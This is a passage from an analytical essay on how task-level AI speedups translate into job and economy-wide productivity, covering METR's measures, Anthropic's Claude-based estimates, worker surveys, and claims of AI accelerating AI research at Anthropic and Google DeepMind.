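That is a fourfold speedup of the whole job. Even if the tool were instant, the work it speeds up would have to fill at least three-quarters of the week. If it made that work ten times faster, the work would have to fill 83% of the week. In a 40-hour week with six hours of meetings and email, the other 34 hours would have to shrink to four.

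The essay describes a job that could meet those conditions. Writing code to clean data and build reports was "by far the biggest part" of it. Projects were small and often done by one person. The code ran on the analyst's own machine or the employer's cloud, so nobody had to release it to users. The writer once spent weeks on a geographical analysis until an engineer at a talk suggested the solution, and thinks one conversation with an AI tool would now be enough. So AI would also have removed some of the wait for other people's knowledge.

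The estimate is plausible for that job, though it rests on memory and nobody has tested it. The author also knew the employer's data, which a new analyst or an agent would have to learn. The author now writes many more tests and thinks a data scientist still has to ask the right questions and doubt results that look too good.

*The Revenge of the Data Scientist* describes a different job, in which most of the work is designing experiments and metrics and finding out why a system fails. It argues that training models was never the main part. Both accounts can be accurate, because companies give the same title to people who build weekly reports and people who decide what to measure. The churn project is closer to the second job. Cleaning and modelling take up 24 of its 60 hours, so even if AI did both instantly, the project would still take 36 hours. To finish in 15 hours, the company would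 also have to cut the time spent on framing, access, checking and presenting by more than half.

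## Doing more of the work the tool makes cheap

In the churn example, the data scientist did the same work with AI as without it, but in practice people change what they do when part of it becomes faster. Suppose she used to make five charts for a project, each taking an hour. With AI a chart takes two minutes, so she makes 60, including churn by city and by phone model. Those 60 charts take her two hours and would have taken 60 hours by hand, a task speedup of 30. But without AI she would have made only five charts in five hours, so the project is just three hours shorter. Any further gain depends on how useful the other 55 charts are to the head of product.

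Developers seem to make a similar shift. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper indicating that AI can lead open-source developers to spend more time writing code and less on project management, such as reviewing contributions and keeping lists of issues. If review is what limits releases, this shift takes time away from the work that holds them up.

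### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three ways to measure the gain from AI. The speedup on old tasks is how much faster someone can now do the work she did on a typical day before AI. The speedup on new tasks is how much longer the work she does today would take her without AI. The value gain is the factor by which the value of her total output rises.

In the note's example, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her day equally, and finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

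Her old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33, or 33% more output per hour. Her new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken twelve, a speedup of 1.5. For the value gain, METR supposes that her output is worth √(documents × pull requests). That rises from 4 to about 5.66, a gain of 1.41. A more extreme version of the example starts with pull requests that take five hours and cuts them to one:

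| | Pull requests 2 times faster | Pull requests 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A day's output without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Speedup on old tasks | 1.33 (+33%) | 1.67 (+67%) |
| Value gain | 1.41 (+41%) | 2.24 (+124%) |
| Speedup on new tasks | 1.50 (+50%) | 3.00 (+200%) |

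The speedup on old tasks is Amdahl's law, with *p* as the share of her time that went on pull requests before AI. The speedup on new tasks uses the share of her time that goes on them now. If that share is *w* and the tool makes the tasks *s* times faster, the formula is

speedup on new tasks = (1 − w) + w × s

This gain has no upper limit. If pull requests became 100 times faster and still took half her day, the speedup would be 50.5 on new tasks and 1.98 on old tasks. Value would rise by a factor of 10 if the square-root formula still held.

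The value gain falls between the other two because the engineer chooses how to spend her day. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and produced a third more of everything, about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests. She chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so that output must be worth at least as much, and the value gain is at least 1.33. Without AI, she could have produced her new mix at two-thirds the scale, about 2.7 documents and 5.3 pull requests. She chose four of each instead, so the value gain is at most 1.5.

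The measures differ more when one task can more easily replace the other. The square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. With a σ of 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated for GitHub developers, the three figures for the first example would be 1.33, 1.35 and 1.37. With a σ of 4, they would be 1.33, 1.65 and 1.89. If the parts of a job can't replace one another, people have little reason to shift their time, and the choice of measure hardly matters.

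*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind the ordering: the person divides a fixed number of hours to produce the most value, AI makes no task slower, and doing twice as much of every task doubles the value. The third is doubtful for something like charts. Without it, the value gain no longer has a single definition, because the factor by which AI cuts the time needed to match her old output may differ from the factor for her new output.

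The speedup on the new mix of work can also be smaller than the speedup on the old mix if people misjudge how much time the tool saves. Suppose AI makes documents take 1.25 hours instead of one, but the engineer believes it speeds them up, so she moves to six hours of documents and two of pull requests. The work from her old eight-hour day takes seven hours with AI, a speedup of 1.14. Her new day's work, 4.8 documents and four pull requests, would have taken 8.8 hours without AI, a speedup of only 1.10. METR lists other reasons people might not choose the most valuable mix. They may use a tool that slows them down today to learn it, or their employer may give them little reason to care.

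### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time savings suggest. Elsewhere it gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, her speedup on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours.

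The website would have taken 120 hours by hand, and she never built it, so it was presumably worth less to her than 120 hours of her other work. Now it takes four hours and she builds it, so it is presumably worth at least four hours of that work. If it is worth ten, her 40-hour week produces as much value as 46 hours of her old work, a value gain of 1.15.

Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began using Claude Code to build personal apps once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had also cut the time, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, but they call the gain in value modest because he had built almost no apps before. They suspect that such tasks help explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while growth in the wider economy remains modest.

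That argument shows only that the apps were worth less than the time they once took to build. An app worth 100 hours and an app worth five look the same in a time record if both would have taken 120 hours by hand. To tell them apart, someone has to judge the apps or track whether anyone uses them. New apps surged on Apple's and Google's stores while total early use stayed flat, which is the pattern Cadillac tasks would produce across a whole market.

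In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 48% of the Claude users who mentioned effects on their productivity described doing a wider range of work, while 40% emphasized speed. Those who described a wider range included a delivery driver starting an online shop and a landscaper building a music app. These projects could be valuable, but they don't speed up delivery or landscaping work.

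Speedups measured from records of AI-assisted work are usually speedups on new tasks. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) calculates savings factors of 1.5 to 13 for METR's own staff by dividing the estimated time their tasks would have taken without the agent by the time they took with it. Epoch AI's analysis of the Codex repository also measures new tasks. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share dipped below 1% in between, but the rise in 2026 is clear. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

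### An estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, uses new tasks to estimate the gain for the entire US economy. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service and estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user actually spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and AI cut that time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup.

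Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a catalogue of the tasks that make up each American occupation, and weighted each task by its share of the country's wages. They applied Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain from speeding up a task is roughly the task's weight times the natural logarithm of the speedup. In METR's simplified version, Claude helps with tasks that account for about 11% of wages, so a fivefold speedup gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent rate.

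The theorem amounts to assuming a σ of 1. In the engineer's case it gives 0.5 × ln 2 = 0.35, which converts from the logarithm to a factor of 1.41, the same as her value gain. So the formula can convert speedups into value well if the speedup applies to the whole share of work it is multiplied by.

METR doubts that the speedups in Claude's records apply to whole O*NET tasks, because a task such as preparing reports, memos and letters covers many different pieces of work. Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on this task. She spends one hour summarizing documents, which Claude makes five times faster, and nine writing sensitive letters, which it doesn't help with. Claude's records contain only the summaries, so the method applies a speedup of 5 to all ten hours and estimates that AI would save eight of them. Claude actually saves her 48 minutes on her original workload. If she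 now writes five times as many summaries, she still spends ten hours on the task, so a time-use survey would not reveal the error.

The estimate's weights come from the work people did before AI, which on its own might make the estimate too low. METR thinks it is probably too high, because people can easily shift towards the kinds of memo or translation that Claude does best. The size of the error depends on how much they shift, which nobody has measured.

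Anthropic says that people probably bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help most, and that its method misses the time they spend checking or finishing the work afterwards. It also tested Claude's estimates of how long tasks take on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result, since the developers knew the code and Claude saw only a title and a description. But the test covered only software, and Claude tended to overestimate how long the work would take, which would make the speedups look too large.

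In January, Anthropic (2026) recalculated the figure using a million conversations with Claude and a million requests that companies' software sent to it. The table shows the extra growth in labor productivity, in percentage points a year, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Conversations | Requests from companies' software |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2025 estimate (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for tasks where Claude fails | 1.2 | 1.0 |
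| Tasks are complements (σ = 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Complements, and allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tasks are substitutes (σ = 1.5) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The adjustment for failures multiplies each task's gain by the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 67% overall for conversations and 49% for companies' requests. Claude itself judged which attempts succeeded. The adjustment works if people know in advance which parts of a task to give to AI. If they find out by trying, failed attempts also take up time, so the gain is smaller than the adjusted figure.

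The match with the earlier 1.8 isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, and chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier result. Including rarer tasks would have raised the figure to about 5 points a year, simply because more of the economy would have counted as sped up.

The σ values in the table describe how easily one O*NET task replaces another. As METR points out, the calculation still assumes everything within a task speeds up equally, so the revision doesn't answer METR's objection. The data are also becoming dated. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work now happens in long agent sessions.

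### How much faster people think they are

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions asked how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

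The gap is in the direction METR expected, and it is larger than in the engineer example, where a speedup of 3 on new tasks came with a value gain of 2.24. METR expected to find many Cadillac tasks, so it was surprised that the gap wasn't even larger. But the value figures are shaky, partly because two questions that should have produced equivalent answers didn't.

Respondents may also have overstated both figures. METR found many of them through GitHub, academic directories and its staff's own networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR examined seven people who reported a value gain of 10 or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in quantity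 rather than value. METR's own staff, who know how often people misjudge their gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

In METR's 2025 trial, developers' own estimates of AI's effect were about 40 percentage points too favorable. They believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. Survey respondents looking back at March 2025, about when the trial took place, recalled a median value gain of 1.3, which is close to the developers' estimate and far from the measured figure.

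METR knows of no other study that compares people's impressions with experimental results for the same people on the same measure. The estimate of this bias in real software work therefore comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. Their error can't simply be subtracted from the results of a 2026 survey, because the tools have improved and people may have become better at judging them.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found an error in the same direction on a smaller scale. People predicted that simple tasks would take them 43 seconds with a chatbot, but the tasks took 86. On the easiest versions, using AI took longer (70 seconds) than working without it (60 seconds), mainly because writing the prompt took time. These tasks are too short to reveal much about a day's programming, but they suggest that people forget the small amount of time each request takes, which adds up for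 someone who uses a chatbot dozens of times a day.

### Where the saved time goes

Workers can use saved time in many ways, and only some raise the job's output. The most detailed evidence comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can help with, including software development, accounting and teaching.

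Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, just over an hour in a 40-hour week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports average savings of 1.9% across 156 work tasks, with the largest, 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Both averages are far below the speedups from experiments on single tasks, partly because they include the hours when people don't use the tool.

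Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found no difference. Their update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), follows workers to December 2024 and rules out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours, even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

Output may have risen despite this result. In the 2025 version, the researchers estimated that only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains reached their earnings. At that rate, even a 20% rise in output would have raised pay by at most 1.4%, too little for the study to detect. The data also end before agents became common. The finding on hours is more informative because it shows that workers didn't turn the saved time into a shorter recorded week.

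Most chatbot users put the time they saved back into their jobs. When asked how they used it, with more than one answer allowed, 85% said they did other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Chatbots also created new workloads for 12% of users at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, and 8% had taken on entirely new kinds of task. The share taking on new kinds of task was higher, at about 17%, where employers provided training or encouragement.

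About 35% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% consisted of fitting the tools into the workplace. Both kinds of work may be necessary, but they are overhead from using AI. The rest mostly involved generating new material, such as marketing copy, which may or may not be valuable.

Some people fill the time they save with more work, then work longer hours too. Scientific American reports that University of California, Berkeley, researchers found that employees at one American technology company took on more tasks and worked more hours after adopting AI, although the company hadn't required them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch and meetings. Official records like Denmark's would probably miss such work. If someone produces 20% more in 10% more hours, their output per hour rises by only 9%.

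Scientific American also reports figures from Multitudes, which helps businesses track their engineering work. Among more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose 27.2% and commits outside normal hours rose 19.6%. The rise in out-of-hours commits is weaker evidence of overwork than it seems, because developers who commit more at every hour of the day will also commit more in the evening, even if their schedules haven't changed. Multitudes also interviewed engineers, who described more pressure to get work done, which is better evidence of overwork. In Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users, 10% of those who mentioned who benefited from their gains said that employers or clients were asking for more work and getting it. The survey covered only people with personal accounts, so it may understate how often this happens.

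When one person saves time with AI, a colleague may also have to do more work. The Berkeley researchers noted that engineers were helping co-workers finish incomplete software the co-workers had made with AI. In Denmark, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% did, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

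Suppose the budgeting app's product manager uses an agent to build a savings calculator in two hours, a job that would have taken an engineer 20. An engineer then spends six hours fixing its security and making it work with the rest of the app. The product manager would record a speedup of 10, but counting both people's time, it is 2.5. If the company would never have spent 20 hours on a savings calculator, it gains only if the calculator is worth more than the eight hours of staff time.

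## What lets task gains reach the whole job

A gain at one step reaches the finished work only if something changes at the other steps too. People can spend the hours they save on the steps holding up the work, AI can help with later steps, or the company can rearrange the work so that less of it has to wait. The AI laboratories have done all of this to some degree, and they report some of the largest gains.

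### Moving time to the slow steps

*When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

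In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how much more research that much extra code would imply. Kwa splits a researcher's time into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes that each took half the time before AI. In this model, AI speeds up only the coding, and researchers then divide their week to produce the most valuable research. The pass-through formula instead holds effort at each later step fixed.

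If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is 1, the researcher still spends half the week on each. The researcher produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, so research output is √8, or about 2.83, times as high as before. This is a value gain in METR's sense. By Amdahl's law, the speedup on the researcher's old mix of work is only 1.78, and the new mix would have taken 4.5 times as long by hand.

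For any other σ, Kwa uses two formulas. If *g* is the coding speedup and β (beta) is the share of time that went on coding before AI, then

rise in research output: U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

rise in code: M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic reported M but not *g*, so for each σ, Kwa calculates the coding speedup that would produce eight times as much code, then the corresponding rise in research output.

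| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes. If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little without more of the other work, so researchers move most of their coding hours to that work. To produce eight times the code, they then have to write it about 23 times faster, and most of the gain comes from the hours this frees. If σ is 2, code replaces other work easily, so researchers spend most of the week on code and a speedup of 4.8 is enough.

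This stability is partly luck. For small changes around σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. The M of eight here is close to that. If code had risen by a factor of 2.5, the estimate would range from about 1.6 with a σ of 1 to about 1.9 with a σ of 0.25.

The share of time spent coding before AI matters much more. Kwa set it at 50% because that was roughly the median of what the people he asked thought reasonable, and he is very unsure of it. When σ is 1, the gain is 8^β, where β is that share, so a share of 30% gives 1.87, and the 11% that Microsoft developers reported gives only 1.26. Someone who spends little time coding gains little from eight times as much code, however well they use the time they save.

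The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the gain would be about 3.2. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If coding were only half the work, even instant coding could at most double someone's speed on an unchanged mix of tasks. So either AI was helping with much more than code, or respondents were thinking of the tasks it sped up most. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

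### What could make the estimate too high

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times, which would cut the rise in useful code from 8-fold to about 4.4-fold. When he also assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, his model gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. But Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of it.

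Researchers may also write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The model accounts for some of this by treating each extra piece of code as worth less than the one before. It doesn't account for people writing code because they enjoy it, or because their employer wants them to use AI. If they write more code than is useful, the rise in code overstates the rise in research.

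Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, agrees that a twofold gain is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and roughly half of it has very little value, Rush says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times and the argument fails. Rush is also less sure whose output the figure describes, because it averages everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and a few very prolific people could account for much of the rise.

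Anthropic could settle some of this with data that nobody outside the company can collect. It could measure how much shorter its AI-written code gets when someone removes the useless lines, or record how its researchers divide their time.

### Why Kwa's σ is higher than GitHub's

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to estimate σ. He thinks it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's people write code less than 23 times faster than before and still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Under those assumptions, the table shows that σ must be at least 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for GitHub developers. With that value, Kwa's formulas give a coding speedup of about 270 times, with researchers spending 1.5% of their time on code, or 35 minutes of a 40-hour week.

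The conflict may come from the line count. If the real rise in code was 2.5 times, as Rush suggests, and coding takes a fifth of the week, a σ of 0.25 requires a coding speedup of only about 6 times. That speedup is quite believable, so the lower bound of 0.5 on σ holds only if most of the extra code is real.

The two estimates also rest on different evidence. Demirer and colleagues had data on both code and releases, and inferred σ from how much of the gain in code did not carry through to releases. Kwa had no data on research output, so he inferred σ by assuming that researchers spend their time where it is worth most. If they code for fun, his estimate is too high.

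Some of the difference may be real, though. However much code is written, someone still has to assemble a release, test it and decide that it is ready. In research, code can replace some thinking. Instead of spending a week debating which of five ideas to try, a team with enough computing power can have agents build all five and look at the results.

Kwa lets people shift their time between tasks, while Demirer and colleagues hold it fixed. This difference doesn't explain the gap between their estimates, because if people on GitHub did shift their time, the true σ there would be below 0.25.

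### Help at later steps

AI can also help directly with the steps that limit output. Under the pass-through formula with the GitHub values (θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25), ten times as many lines of code would raise releases by about 9%. A tool that produced 25% more pull requests would raise releases by about 11%, because that gain passes through only two more layers, compared with five for lines of code.

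AI can also improve the human effort at each layer. Suppose a tool makes people's effort at one layer 50% more productive, for example by helping them check whether a set of changes belongs together. If nothing else has changed, output at that layer rises by about 7%. If output from the layer below has already doubled, the same tool adds 27%, because effort is now the scarcer input. A company that was disappointed by such a tool before it had coding agents might get a better result now.

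Demirer and colleagues distinguish AI that makes people more productive at a layer from AI that does the layer's work and leaves people only to review it. Supervised agents seem to have helped at several layers on GitHub, since their users' releases rose about twice as much as the formula predicts from the extra lines of code alone. The Docker results make this less certain. Autonomous agents produce whole pull requests, but even a gain that close to the end of the chain can go no further if the next step is already at capacity, as review seems to have been at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

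Automated code review is the most common attempt to ease the load on human reviewers. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website, but doesn't report how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

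AI is also starting to help decide what to do next, which Anthropic considers its human researchers' main remaining advantage. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then had its models propose a next step from the same point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged whose choice was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result doesn't show that the models have better judgment in general, but the increase suggests that their judgment is improving.

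In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the agents' solution didn't work as well on full-sized models. AI can now take over most of the steps between the question and the answer when a program can score every attempt, but much office work can't be scored that way.

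### Rearranging the work

Electricity is an earlier example of a powerful technology that took decades to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. The big gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

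Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove a factory's machines through long shafts and belts. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the shafts, and all the shafts and belts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. When factories first bought electric motors, many used them to turn the same shafts. They saved some fuel but kept the old building and the old order of work.

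The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines on one floor in the order materials moved through them, and stop one for repair without stopping the rest. This layout usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to replace buildings that still worked. Using a statistical comparison across industries, David attributed about half of the increase in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

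A team that gives its developers agents but keeps the same approvals, review queue and monthly release is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. The one-engineer project at Itaú Unibanco went further by removing most hand-offs, though it kept the bank's sign-offs. Software teams may adapt faster than factories did because they don't have to wait for buildings to wear out, but a company's habits, job descriptions and legal duties can also last for years.

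Rearranging work takes time that doesn't show up as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the resulting fall and later rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve, in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its hours for six months writing down its conventions, building automatic tests and connecting agents to its internal tools. AI makes the rest of its work 15% more productive, so it ships 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92 times as much as before, and measured productivity falls by 8%. Later the team puts those hours back into features and ships 30% more than it did originally.

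The early figure is too low because it leaves out the value of the tests and documentation. The later figure overstates the tool's effect because part of the 30% is a return on those six months of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting this kind of hidden investment, which accompanies computers and software, would have put American productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% above the official figure.

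The J-curve can also be used to excuse a lack of progress. A team that is building something useful and a team that is wasting its time can both ship less for six months, so output alone isn't enough to distinguish them. It helps to look at what the team has built, for example whether agents now need fewer corrections or whether tests catch faults that reviewers used to find.

DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, estimated in its 2024 report that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. In the 2025 report, which drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses, AI use was associated with higher throughput, but delivery was still less stable. The researchers describe AI as an amplifier that makes strong teams stronger and exposes the problems of weak ones.

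The 2025 report links larger benefits from AI to several practices, including:

- working in small batches
- using version control well enough to undo changes easily
- giving AI tools access to internal company data
- maintaining good shared platforms for building and releasing software

Teams that paid little attention to users' needs did worse as they used more AI, which fits the surge of new apps that few people used. Working in small batches also makes sense, because a few large repairs in a queue delay everyone more than many small ones do.

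DORA's respondents report on their own teams, and teams with good platforms and tests were probably better run before they used AI. The survey therefore can't show how much a struggling team would gain by improving its platforms and tests. Ordering people to produce more, as the company with the doubling target did, seems to do little on its own.

### The AI laboratories

AI laboratories are among the places where task gains are most likely to raise overall productivity. Their staff build the tools and know how to use them, programs can check the results of much of their work, and the laboratories can change their own procedures. They also have a strong reason to move freed time and money to whatever slows them down.

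The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, the computing power used to train models, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help.

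The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

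METR measured how fast the models improved, not output per hour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, so compute limits a laboratory much as review limits a software team. Kwa cites a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive make research only 1.77 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace.

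Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If the overall pace doubled without extra training compute, algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments didn't grow faster, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

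Cotra's figure is far higher than Kwa's 2.5. The models improved between July and November, and Kwa counted only help with coding. But Cotra's figure also depends on Anthropic not having sped up its purchases of computing power for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably increased its computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can use more computing power, so the company has a strong incentive to provide it. In Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory that doubles its compute for experiments needs twice the labour to double its pace, rather than the 3.5 times it would need with its compute unchanged. Tadepalli calculates that, after allowing for the added compute, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

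METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that conclusion doesn't cover compute for experiments. Dividing the credit is also partly a matter of convention. If Anthropic bought more chips because its researchers suddenly had more experiments to run, the gain depended on both the chips and the additional experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute, which would at least show how much of the growth in compute went to experiments.

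According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% were typical changes and the rest took people as long as before, engineers would be only about 1.14 times as fast. The true figure could be much higher, because steering a change may take two sentences or a day of work. Google attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

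A month later, The News International (2026) reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements can be true if improvements have become harder to find, because AI could then do much of the work behind each improvement while the pace stays the same. Google may also have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking more loosely than the report. Neither statement includes a measure of finished research per hour.
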